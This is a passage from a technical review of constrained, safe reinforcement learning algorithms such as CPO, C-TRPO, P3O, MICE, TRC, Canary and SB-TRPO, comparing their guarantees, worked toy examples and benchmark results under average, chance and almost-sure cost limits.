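$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

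where $\nu$ is again the price of cost and $\lambda$ controls how far the policy moves. Ordinary gradient steps then train the network to imitate $\pi^*$.

For the delivery vehicle, the fast route earns 6 more reward than the slow one and incurs 1 more unit of cost. With $\nu = 5$ and $\lambda = 2$, the odds of taking the fast route rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. If the vehicle currently takes it on 10% of trips, the target policy takes it on 15.5%. With $\nu = 6$, the policy does not change.

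The network can only approximate this target, and FOCOPS adjusts $\nu$ gradually, so it has the same kind of delay as Lagrangian methods. Milosevic and colleagues found that FOCOPS and similar algorithms achieved good returns but had high cost regret. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS achieved a return of 2,998, but its final cost was 36.9 and its cost regret was about three times CPO's.

### Updates with no feasible step

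When the trust region contains no policy within the limit, CPO switches to a recovery step that ignores return. A penalty on the excess makes this switch unnecessary, because every policy then has a score, even if it breaks the limit. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), published by Linrui Zhang and colleagues in 2022, maximises

$$\text{return surrogate} - \sigma\,\max\big(0,\; \text{cost surrogate} - d\big),$$

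with PPO's clipping in place of a trust region. If $\sigma$ exceeds the Lagrange multiplier, which is 6 for the two roads, this problem has the same solutions as the constrained one.

The designer doesn't know the multiplier in advance, so a large coefficient $\sigma$ is the safe choice. But *CSPO* points out that a large $\sigma$ also magnifies errors in the estimated gradient. P3O had the lowest cost regret of the ten algorithms on six of the eight tasks, but it gave up nearly all the reward on some of them. On RacecarCircle, where a car earns reward for driving round a circle, P3O scored 0.9 and CPO scored 29.8. Milosevic and colleagues attribute P3O's low returns to the wide margin it keeps below the cost limit.

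Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the same penalty with a trust region. In the two-weight problem, their method (FCPO) maximises $g^Tx - \sigma\max(0, c + b^Tx)$ inside the circle. With $\sigma = 2$, it takes exactly CPO's step when the excess is −1.5, −0.2 or 0.5, because CPO's price in those cases is at most 1.58. The two methods differ only at an excess of 1.5:

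| Method | Step | Change in return | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.5 |
| FCPO, $\sigma = 2$ | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.79 |
| FCPO, $\sigma = 10$ | (−0.99, 0.11) | −0.88 | 0.51 |

So $\sigma$ determines how much return FCPO gives up to recover quickly, and a large value reproduces CPO's recovery step almost exactly.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\sigma$, the violation never grows from one policy to the next, whether or not the starting policy is feasible. Once a policy is feasible, later ones stay feasible and their return never falls. The proof applies to an update that includes the full worst-case error terms, like the conservative update that Achiam and colleagues considered before CPO. Because these terms may lead to very small steps, Sun and colleagues drop them in the practical algorithm and limit the KL divergence instead.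 The practical algorithm therefore lacks the guarantee of steady improvement.

FCPO also avoids CPO's matrix calculations by splitting each update into simpler problems that need only first derivatives. Sun and colleagues report that FCPO beat the baselines on return and constraint satisfaction in most tasks.

### Slowing down before the limit

None of these changes makes the agent approach the limit more carefully. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), by Yongshuai Liu, Jiaxin Ding and Xin Liu (2020), does this by adding a barrier to the objective:

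$$J(\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\ln\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. For the two roads, the best policy under this objective takes the fast route with probability $0.3 - 1/(6t)$ and earns $5.8 - 1/t$. At $t = 20$, it takes the fast route on 29.2% of trips and earns 5.75. The barrier therefore keeps the return slightly below the best feasible value. The barrier also requires a feasible starting policy, because the logarithm is undefined above the limit.

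Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), the method in *Embedding Safety into RL*, puts the barrier in the trust region instead. The objective stays the same, so the best feasible policy does too. Let $m = d - J_C(\pi_k)$ be the current slack and $u$ the increase in cost that the surrogate predicts. C-TRPO requires

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_k) + \beta\left[u + (m-u)\ln\frac{m-u}{m}\right] \le \delta$$

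and rules out any policy for which $u$ exceeds $m$. The term in brackets measures how much of the slack the update uses up. Raising the cost by 0.1 adds 0.0034 to the divergence when the slack is 1.5, but 0.031 when the slack is 0.2. The same increase thus takes up nine times as much of the trust region when the policy is near the limit.

Like TRPO, the algorithm uses a quadratic approximation of the divergence. The barrier changes $H$ to $H + (\beta/m)\,bb^T$, which flattens the ellipsoid in the direction of rising cost. With $r$ and $s$ as in CPO's formulas, the step still has the direction $H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$, but the price is now

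$$\nu = \frac{\beta r}{m + \beta s}.$$

In the two-weight problem with $\beta = 1$, C-TRPO's multiplier on the cost is $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the slack. At a slack of 1.5, the multiplier is 0.40, while CPO's is zero. At a slack of 0.2, it is 0.83, and C-TRPO proposes the step $(0.15, 0.93)$, which leaves about a quarter of the slack unused. As the slack goes to zero, the multiplier approaches 1 and the policy moves parallel to the limit.

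A policy that has just recovered from a violation has hardly any slack, so the flattened trust region prevents its cost from moving much in either direction. Milosevic and colleagues found that such a policy could get stuck at the limit, so they continue the recovery steps until the cost is below 80% of the limit, a threshold of 20 in their experiments.

#### What C-TRPO guarantees

If C-TRPO started from a feasible policy and could use the exact divergence, it would never break the cost limit. But computing that divergence requires the true cost of the proposed policy, which the agent doesn't have. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, with infinitely small steps, the policy stays safe and its return converges to the best feasible value. The proof covers finite problems with a policy model that can represent every policy.

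The worst-case bound for the practical update is CPO's bound with a smaller $\delta$, because the barrier takes up part of the trust region. If the barrier takes up half, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the allowed excess falls from about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ to $990\,\epsilon$, and the bound is still far too loose to be useful.

The barrier in the code is also softer than the one in the theory. The exact divergence goes to infinity as the new policy approaches the limit, but the surrogate reverses the order of the two policies, and with the function chosen for the experiments, the term in brackets rises only to $m$. The algorithm still rejects any step it predicts will cross the limit, but when little slack remains, a step may go right up to the limit.

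#### C-TRPO in the experiments

C-TRPO earned almost the same return as CPO, with a difference of less than 3% on six of the eight tasks. (Both scored around 1 on the other two.) It reduced cost regret mainly in the running tasks:

| Task | CPO return | C-TRPO return | CPO cost regret | C-TRPO cost regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 244 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,824 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 105 |
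| Hopper | 1,696 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 1,056 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,513 | 117 | 186 |
| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 1,466 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 2,460 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 6,300 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,626 |

Milosevic and colleagues describe C-TRPO as safe at the end of training, which is true of its average over all the tasks. But its final cost exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, averaging 36.8 on CarButton.

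The longer recovery phase could have explained C-TRPO's improvement over CPO, so they tested both algorithms with and without it. The longer phase made both safer, but C-TRPO without it still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, which is good evidence that the new trust region helps. They also added random noise to the estimated cost values on Ant, and cost regret rose with the amount of noise, so C-TRPO still depends on cost estimates even though it makes better use of them.

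### The same path without the matrix

C-TRPO needs the same matrix calculations as TRPO, which makes it hard to use with large networks. A later preprint, *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025), replaces these calculations with a penalty added to PPO. The central path is the route that the best policy follows if the designer starts with a strong barrier and gradually weakens it. This route approaches the cost limit from inside and reaches it only at the end.

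The new method, C3PO, uses a logarithmic barrier, for which the barrier term depends only on $u/m$, the fraction of the slack that the update uses up. A limit on this term is therefore the same as a rule that the cost may rise by at most a fixed fraction $w$ of the slack. C3PO enforces the rule with a penalty:

$$\text{return surrogate} - \sigma\max(0,\; u - wm).$$

In the experiments, $w$ was 0.05. If the vehicle takes the fast route on 10% of trips and the limit is 30%, the first update may raise that to 11%, the second to 11.95%, and the 45th to about 28%. With $w = 1$, C3PO is the same as P3O, which would aim for 30% from the first update. C3PO also switches to P3O's penalty when the policy is over the limit, so it needs no separate recovery step.

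For the surrogate problem, the preprint proves that the penalty gives the same solutions as the barrier for updates that are expected to raise the cost, given a large enough $\sigma$ and the right $w$. The proofs don't bound the true cost of the next policy, and the preprint leaves further guarantees to future work.

C3PO used the same eight tasks, cost limit and number of runs as C-TRPO, with seven baselines in the results table, one of them unconstrained:

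| Task | C3PO return (cost) | C-TRPO return (cost) | P3O return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,122 (21.2) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,020 (27.0) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 5,492 (4.2) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,621 (17.7) | 1,633 (14.6) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 0.9 (13.1) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 5.7 (17.1) |
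| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 0.2 (40.9) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (14.1) |

The table only partly supports Milosevic and colleagues' claim that C3PO consistently earns more reward than earlier penalty methods while keeping more strictly to the limit. C3PO did far better than P3O on RacecarCircle and PointPush, but P3O earned more reward on three of the four running tasks. On PointGoal and CarButton, C3PO earned more by breaking the limit.

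They also argue that staying feasible from early in training can improve the final return, because an agent that reaches the limit too soon may get trapped in a poor local optimum. This would matter a good deal if it held generally, since most people expect safe training to reduce the final return. So far the evidence is mainly learning curves that the preprint describes as hand-picked.

### Cost estimates that are too low

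All these updates depend on the estimated cost. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from CPO and PID Lagrangian with the average cost over 1,000 episodes, and found that the estimates were consistently too low in several environments.

Their explanation is that minimising a noisy estimate favours actions whose cost is underestimated. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 0.5 three times out of four and 1.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.75. The agent then uses the lower estimate to calculate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads to them.

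This argument applies to methods that choose actions by minimising a learned cost. CPO instead estimates the cost of its current randomised policy from that policy's own episodes. The measured bias is worrying whatever its cause, but some of it may therefore come from something else, such as a value network whose estimates lag behind rising costs.

Their remedy, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), adds an extra cost near places where the agent has recently been unsafe. It works like this:

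1. Store the unsafe states that the previous policy visited, in a compressed form.
2. For each new state, find the ten nearest stored states.
3. Give each of them a similarity score of $\xi/(\ell^2 + \xi)$, where $\ell$ is the distance and $\xi = 0.001$.
4. Add up the scores, take the square root and normalise the result to get the extra cost $c^I$.

An identical state scores 1, while one at a distance of 0.1 scores only 0.09, so the extra cost applies close to known danger. MICE multiplies it by a weight $\eta$, which changes with the estimation error $e_n$ (the estimate minus the observed cost):

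$$\eta_{n+1} = \max\left\{0,\; \gamma^n\left(\eta_n - \frac{\alpha e_n}{c^I}\right)\right\}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If the estimate was too low, $e_n$ is negative and the correction raises the weight. The factor $\gamma^n$ makes the extra cost fade over many updates, which allows Gao and colleagues to prove that the estimates converge to the true values, but only for finite problems with a table of values and unlimited visits to every state-action pair.

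MICE's bound on the next policy's cost is CPO's bound minus the policy's expected total extra cost. This makes the bound tighter, but lowering CPO's limit by the same amount would tighten it equally. In effect, MICE is a form of the cost shaping that Achiam and colleagues used in 2017, with a memory instead of a network that predicts danger.

To test whether the extra cost is applied in the right places, Gao and colleagues replaced it with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This suggests that the memory does more than make the agent cautious everywhere.

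The main experiments covered four navigation and four running tasks, with six runs of 10 million steps each and a cost limit of 25. Gao and colleagues applied MICE to both CPO and PID Lagrangian. The main baselines were PID Lagrangian, the projection method CUP, and two methods that aim for zero violations. In the running tasks, MICE kept average cost below the limit throughout training and achieved a higher return than the two zero-violation methods. It also reduced violations in the navigation tasks and brought the estimation error close to zero. The agent must still visit unsafe states before it can add them to its memory, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when such visits would be too expensive.

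### The shortest way back

*CSPO* addresses the steps that an agent takes after a violation. Its surcharge on the price comes from finding the smallest change in the weights that returns the policy to the linearised limit:

$$x = -\frac{c}{\|b\|^2}\,b.$$

With an excess of 0.5 and $b = (1, 0)$, this step is $(-0.5, 0)$. If the cost is twice as steep, so that $b = (2, 0)$, a step of $(-0.25, 0)$ is enough. CSPO is designed to remove only a fraction $\kappa$ of the excess, because the estimated gradient is noisy. Unlike CPO's recovery step, it also continues to optimise reward.

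If the violation is above a threshold proportional to $1/\kappa$, the theory guarantees that a small enough gradient step reduces it. Below that threshold, the reward gradient may still push the cost up. The guarantee also assumes exact gradients, while the code uses clipped estimates, smooths the scaling factor over time and keeps it fixed during each policy update.

In the nine-task tests, which had 11 baselines, CSPO achieved a higher return than C-TRPO on every task except HalfCheetah, where CSPO scored 2,008, C-TRPO 2,749 and FOCOPS 2,871, all within the limit. On Humanoid, CSPO took an average of 2.3 training epochs to recover where the cost was relatively flat and 6.2 where it was steep, and its return hardly changed during recovery. CSPO deliberately recovers more slowly where the cost is steep, to avoid overshooting.

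### How the methods compare

The guarantees in the table below are for the ideal updates, which use exact quantities. The counts show how often the average cost at the end of training exceeded 25. The counts for IPO and CSPO come from *CSPO*, and the others from the two sets of experiments by Milosevic and colleagues.

| Method | Change to the update | Ideal guarantee | Result in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
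| CPO | – | Violation has an upper bound | Over the limit on 5 of 8 tasks |
| PCPO | Reward step, then projection | Meets the linearised limit | 3 of 8 |
| FOCOPS | Solves for the policy, then fits the network | Best local update at the right prices | 5 of 8 |
| IPO | Barrier in the objective | Return within $1/t$ of the best | 8 of 9 |
| P3O | Penalty on the excess | Same solutions if the penalty is large enough | 2 of 8 |
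| C-TRPO | Barrier in the trust region | No violations from a feasible start | 3 of 8 |
| C3PO | Uses a fixed fraction of the slack | Same solutions as a barrier constraint | 2 of 8 |
| MICE | Extra cost near known danger | CPO's bound minus the extra cost | Within the limit throughout on 4 running tasks |
| CSPO | Recovery scaled to the steepness of the cost | Large violations shrink | 0 of 9 |
| FCPO | Penalty inside a trust region | Violations never grow | Better than baselines on most tasks |

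The counts are less precise than they look, because the same algorithm can meet the cost limit of 25 in one paper and exceed it in another. C-TRPO's average final cost on PointGoal was 29.6 in its original paper, 23.3 in the C3PO preprint and 24.8 in *CSPO*. With five runs per task, a difference of a few units near the limit is weak evidence that one method is safer than another.

Failures on CarButton were more consistent. C-TRPO's cost was between 34 and 37 in all three papers. In the original C-TRPO experiments, only TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO with PID control met the limit, with returns of about 0 and −1.2. CSPO met the limit in its own tests with a return of 0.70.

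## Limits on averages, on rare bad episodes and on every step

Most of the experiments so far limited the average cost per episode to 25. Suppose a steady policy costs exactly 25 in every episode, while an erratic policy costs 0 in 95% of episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Both average 25, so both are feasible, and if they earn the same return, they are equally good solutions to the constrained problem. But if the robot breaks when the cost of an episode reaches 100, the erratic policy breaks it in 5% of episodes and the steady policy never does.

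A policy can be optimal under an average limit and still exceed that limit in many episodes. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent earns 1 and suffers 1 unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops when it goes right. Under an average limit of 5, going left with probability 5/6 at every step is optimal, but the damage exceeds 5 in about a third of episodes and 20 in about 2%. An agent that counts its damage and stops after going left five times earns the same 5 on average and never exceeds the limit. Both policies are optimal under the average limit, so optimising under it can produce either one.

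### What each kind of limit measures

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review seven common kinds of constraint. Some apply to the total cost $C$ of an episode and others to each step. A chance constraint limits the probability of an expensive episode:

$$P(C > d) \le \rho.$$

Value at risk, a term from finance, expresses the same requirement as an amount of cost. $\text{VaR}_\rho$ is the lowest cost that the agent exceeds in at most a fraction $\rho$ of episodes, so requiring $\text{VaR}_\rho \le d$ is equivalent to the chance constraint. Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst fraction $\rho$ of episodes:

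$$\text{CVaR}_\rho = \min_\eta\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\eta)\big]\right).$$

A per-state constraint concerns visits to a set of unsafe states. It can limit either their average number or the probability of making any.

Almost-sure constraints must hold with probability one. They can apply to the total cost, $P(C \le d) = 1$, or to the cost of every step. Limits on every step suit motors, for example, because exceeding a torque limit even once can cause irreversible damage, as Kushwaha and colleagues note. The threshold can also change from step to step, like a speed limit along a road. A weaker version limits only the average cost at each step.

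To apply all of these to the two policies, suppose that an episode has 1,000 steps, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, and the unsafe steps occur at random times.

| Quantity under the limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cost, or average visits to unsafe states | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of a total above 100 | 0 | 5% |
| Value at risk, $\rho$ = 10% | 25 | 0 |
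| Value at risk, $\rho$ = 2% | 25 | 500 |
| Conditional value at risk, $\rho$ = 10% | 25 | 250 |
| Conditional value at risk, $\rho$ = 2% | 25 | 500 |
| Chance of visiting any unsafe state | 100% | 5% |
| Average cost at each step | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Largest possible total | 25 | 500 |
| Largest possible cost of one step | 1 | 1 |

So which policy is safer depends on the harm. If a single contact with a person is unacceptable, the erratic policy is much better, because 95% of its episodes have none. A chance constraint does not measure the severity of the bad episodes. If each had a cost of 50,000 instead of 500, the chance of exceeding 100 would still be 5%, although the average would rise to 2,500.

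### Turning a chance into an average

Algorithms such as CPO need a constraint on the average of summed costs. Wachi and colleagues describe the standard way to get one, which is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps to $\rho$. This also keeps the probability of any unsafe step within $\rho$. The quadrotor's guarantee relied on the same method.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the cost to limit the probability that an episode includes an unsafe state to $\rho$. In an episode with $T+1$ steps, each unsafe state costs $1 - \rho/(T+1)$ and each safe one costs $-\rho/(T+1)$. The total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\rho$, so keeping its average at or below zero keeps the probability at or below $\rho$. With discounting, the probability can exceed $\rho$ slightly, but the excess shrinks to zero as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1.

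The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can be very strict. The erratic policy visits an unsafe state in only 5% of episodes, but its expected number of visits is 25. To meet a 5% limit by lowering that number to 0.05, it would have to reduce its bad episodes to 0.01%. If the cost is 1 for the first unsafe step and 0 afterwards, the average cost equals the probability exactly, but the signal becomes rare. At a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 100 episodes contains only two examples on average.

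### Conditional value at risk in a trust region

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, extended CPO to conditional value at risk. Because estimating it from samples takes a lot of computation, they assume that an episode's total cost follows a normal distribution. Then only the mean and the standard deviation $\sigma$ matter:

$$\text{CVaR}_\rho \approx J_C + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\rho))}{\rho}\,\sigma,$$

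where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Kim and Oh set $\rho$ to 12.5%, which makes the factor in front of $\sigma$ about 1.65.

TRC's update maximises the return surrogate inside the trust region while keeping this estimate below the limit. It needs one new surrogate, for the average squared cost, which it uses to calculate $\sigma$. TRC uses the same approximations and recovery step as CPO, with this estimate in place of the average cost.

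For the erratic policy, $\sigma$ is 109. The formula gives 204 at 12.5%, close to the true value of 200, but 289 at 2%, where the true value is 500. The normal assumption therefore causes little error here at Kim and Oh's setting, but it badly understates rarer risks. Tangri and Calliess measured a similar problem in trained agents. On two tasks, a normal distribution would have predicted violation rates of around $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$. The actual rates were about two million and thirty thousand times higher.

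Kim and Oh tested TRC in Safety Gym with five runs per task. Their score divides total reward by one plus the number of violations. TRC scored 12.9 with the point robot, 15.6 with the car and 11.1 with Doggo, while CPO scored 8.3, 12.9 and 6.0. TRC kept the conditional value at risk below the limit of 0.025 per step in all three tasks, while CPO's values were between 0.041 and 0.058. But Kim and Oh also calculated these values with the formula that assumes a normal distribution, so the results don't test that assumption.

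They also trained agents in simulation to drive a Jackal, a wheeled robot, and then ran each agent for ten episodes on the real robot. TRC never hit an obstacle and earned a reward of 12.5. CPO hit an obstacle in four of the ten episodes and earned 3.2. WCSAC, a Lagrangian method for the same kind of constraint, had no collisions either, but its reward was −0.6. These results are encouraging for TRC, but having no collisions in ten episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate as high as about 26% of episodes.

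### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess avoid the normal assumption. Cantelli's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite mean and variance. For any $d$ above the mean,

$$P(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d - J_C)^2}.$$

The steady policy has no variance, so its bound is zero. The erratic policy has a variance of $0.05 \times 500^2 - 25^2 = 11{,}875$. At $d = 100$, the bound is

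$$\frac{11{,}875}{11{,}875 + 75^2} \approx 68\%,$$

but the true chance is 5%. At $d = 500$, the same inequality gives exactly 5%, which is correct. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter for distributions in general. But the distribution that reaches 68% at 100 has a cost of −133 in the remaining episodes, and a count of collisions can't be negative. For non-negative costs, Markov's inequality uses only the mean and already gives a better bound at 100, namely 25/100, or 25%.

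Requiring Cantelli's bound to be at most $\rho$ leads to the constraint

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (d - J_C)^2, \qquad J_C \le d.$$

With $\rho$ at 2%, the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost. If the limit is 100, bad episodes cost 500 and all others cost nothing, at most about one episode in 1,200 may be bad. The chance constraint itself allows 2% of episodes to be bad, which is about 25 times as many.

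Tangri and Calliess's algorithm, Canary, maximises the return surrogate inside the trust region, subject to surrogates for both parts of this constraint. The variance is difficult to handle because the square of a total is not a sum of separate costs for each step. If the total so far is $y$ and the next step costs $c$, the square grows by $c^2 + 2yc$. For example, a step that costs 1 adds 1 to the square when the total is 0, but 201 when the total is 100. Canary therefore adds the running total to the state and treats $c^2 + 2yc$ as a second cost, with an adjustment for discounting.

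Tangri and Calliess compared Canary with other methods on three tasks, with 30 runs each and $\rho$ set to 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot incurs a cost equal to the energy it uses. PointGoal is a navigation task, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles that add a cost of 1 per visit. In these tests, CPO had a limit on the probability of a high-cost episode, and CVaR-CPO had a limit on conditional value at risk.

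| Task and cost limit | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

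Canary was the most reliable overall, but its caution greatly reduced its return. On EcoAnt, unconstrained PPO achieved a return of 1,321. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO met the chance constraint in as many runs as Canary and had a higher average return, though its returns varied widely.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no Canary run satisfied the Cantelli constraint, which requires the cost limit to be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost. The limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the average on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. Most runs still met the 2% limit on the probability of exceeding the cost limit, because Cantelli's inequality is loose. The results therefore support Canary as a cautious method in practice, but they don't demonstrate its formal guarantee.

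Canary's other advantage is a steadier estimate. The noise in CPO's estimate depends on how many episodes exceed the limit, while the noise in Canary's depends on how many have any cost. This helps on EcoAnt, where all movement uses energy. It would not help with the erratic policy at a limit of 100, because every episode with a cost exceeds that limit.

### When no cost is acceptable

If the limit is zero, average and almost-sure constraints are equivalent, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is always zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that zero is the right limit when any cost means a catastrophe.

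Existing methods handle a limit of zero poorly. A Lagrange multiplier can never fall, because the expected cost is never below the limit. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps that ignore reward, and can get stuck as a result. Suppose the delivery vehicle's fast route leads to a ford, where crossing has a cost and waiting doesn't. The best safe plan is to take the fast route and wait. But as long as the vehicle sometimes crosses, taking the fast route more often raises the expected cost. In an example with this structure, Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO never makes the equivalent of the fast route more likely than it was at the start.

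SB-TRPO asks for less. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region, the update is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_k) - \beta\,\big(J_C(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi) \le \delta.$$

The safety bias $\beta$ is the fraction of the achievable cost reduction that each update must deliver. A value of 1 reproduces CPO, and Wagner and colleagues use 0.75. They prove that, for finite problems and exact updates, the cost converges to its minimum and, if $\beta$ is below 1, the return converges to the best value possible at that cost.

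In practice, SB-TRPO mixes the step that raises return most with the step that lowers cost most. In the two-weight problem with an excess of 1.5, CPO's recovery step is $(-1, 0)$, which loses 1 unit of return. The ideal SB-TRPO step is $(-0.75, 0.66)$, which loses only 0.09. The mixture is $(-0.75, 0.10)$, which loses 0.65, so it loses much of the ideal step's advantage over CPO when reward and cost conflict this strongly.

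Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with five runs each. They set a cost limit of zero for all ten baselines. They measured the share of episodes with no cost and the "safe reward", the average return with every unsafe episode counted as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO episodes without cost | SB-TRPO safe reward | CPO episodes without cost | CPO safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
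| CarCircle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 |
| PointPush | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 |
| CarPush | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 |
| PointGoal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 |
| CarGoal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 |
| Hopper | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 |
| Swimmer | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 |

Unlike CPO, SB-TRPO learned to do every task. But it had an unsafe event in a third of the Goal episodes, which is a lot for a method aimed at hard constraints. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks and recommend extra safeguards in deployment.

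### Zero violations during training

Wagner and colleagues want only the final policy to be safe, and assume training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. Other researchers also aim to avoid any violations during training. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, point out that most constrained algorithms can't achieve this because they learn what is unsafe by comparing safe episodes with unsafe ones. Even on a simple inverted pendulum, earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe episodes.

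Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS, learns a model of the environment and a barrier certificate, a function $h$ that marks out a safe region. The function must be non-negative at the start and negative in every unsafe state. If $h$ is non-negative in a state, it must also be non-negative in every next state that is possible under the model. An agent that starts inside the region then never leaves it. CRABS explores inside the region, improves the model with the new data, and tries to enlarge the region.

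CRABS had no violations in the experiments, including a task where the agent must swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees. But the conditions were favourable:

- The environments had only two to four state coordinates.
- The agent began with a policy that was safe but earned almost nothing.
- The designer specified the unsafe states in advance.
- The environment was deterministic, and the theory requires the model's range of predictions always to contain the true next state.

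CRABS also checks the last condition on $h$ by searching for counterexamples, and the search could miss one. Luo and Ma say they don't offer a formal guarantee for the whole system.

Other work achieves zero violations through something outside the learning algorithm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations on two Safety Gymnasium tasks when a valid safety filter overrides dangerous actions. An approximate filter allowed some violations, but fewer than CPO. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), four methods enter no unsafe states during training because they train entirely in a learned simulator. A standard agent trained in the real environment spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe.

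*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, its policies remain strictly feasible throughout training. If the limit is on average cost, these policies can still have unsafe episodes. For example, the erratic policy is strictly feasible under any average limit above 25.

### When an average is the right limit

For some costs, such as tyre wear, the average is what matters. Suppose a company runs 10,000 trips. The steady policy uses up 250,000 units of tyre. The erratic policy's total has a standard deviation of about 10,900, so it will usually be within 9% of that figure. The company pays for the total and has little reason to care which trips caused the wear. Wagner and colleagues also accept positive limits for wear and resource use.

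Some budgets, though, apply to every episode rather than to the average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. This limit has to hold on every trip, because a car whose average consumption per trip equals the battery's capacity would run out of charge on many of them.

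Average limits are also easier to work with. They keep the linear structure that the linear programme and the zero duality gap depend on. Kushwaha and colleagues note that risk measures typically break this structure. Average limits also remain usable when some risk is unavoidable. If a gust of wind can push a drone out of its permitted corridor whatever the controller does, no policy satisfies an almost-sure constraint, but the designer can still limit how often this happens on average.

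## How large the gap is, and what it consists of

An agent trained under a cost limit usually earns less reward than one trained on reward alone. Part of this gap exists because the limit rules out some of the most rewarding behaviour. The rest exists because the learning algorithm fails to find the best policy the limit allows, and a better algorithm could close this part of the gap. The gap in published scores is often large, but the scores rarely show how much of it a better algorithm could close.

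### Price and shortfall

Let $J^*$ be the best return without a limit, $J^*_d$ the best feasible return at limit $d$, and $J(\pi)$ the return of the policy that training actually produced. Then

$$J^* - J(\pi) = \underbrace{(J^* - J^*_d)}_{\text{price of the constraint}} + \underbrace{(J^*_d - J(\pi))}_{\text{learning shortfall}}.$$

For the delivery vehicle, $J^*$ is 10, and the best feasible return at a limit of 0.3 is 5.8. An overcautious learner that always takes the slow route gets a return of 4, which is 6 below $J^*$. Of that gap, 4.2 is due to the constraint and 1.8 is learning shortfall. Raising the limit to 0.6 would reduce the loss due to the constraint to 2.4, and raising it to 1 would eliminate that loss.

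This split makes sense only if the learned policy is feasible. A vehicle that takes the fast route on 80% of trips earns 8.8, 3 more than the best feasible policy. Its shortfall is negative only because it breaks the limit.

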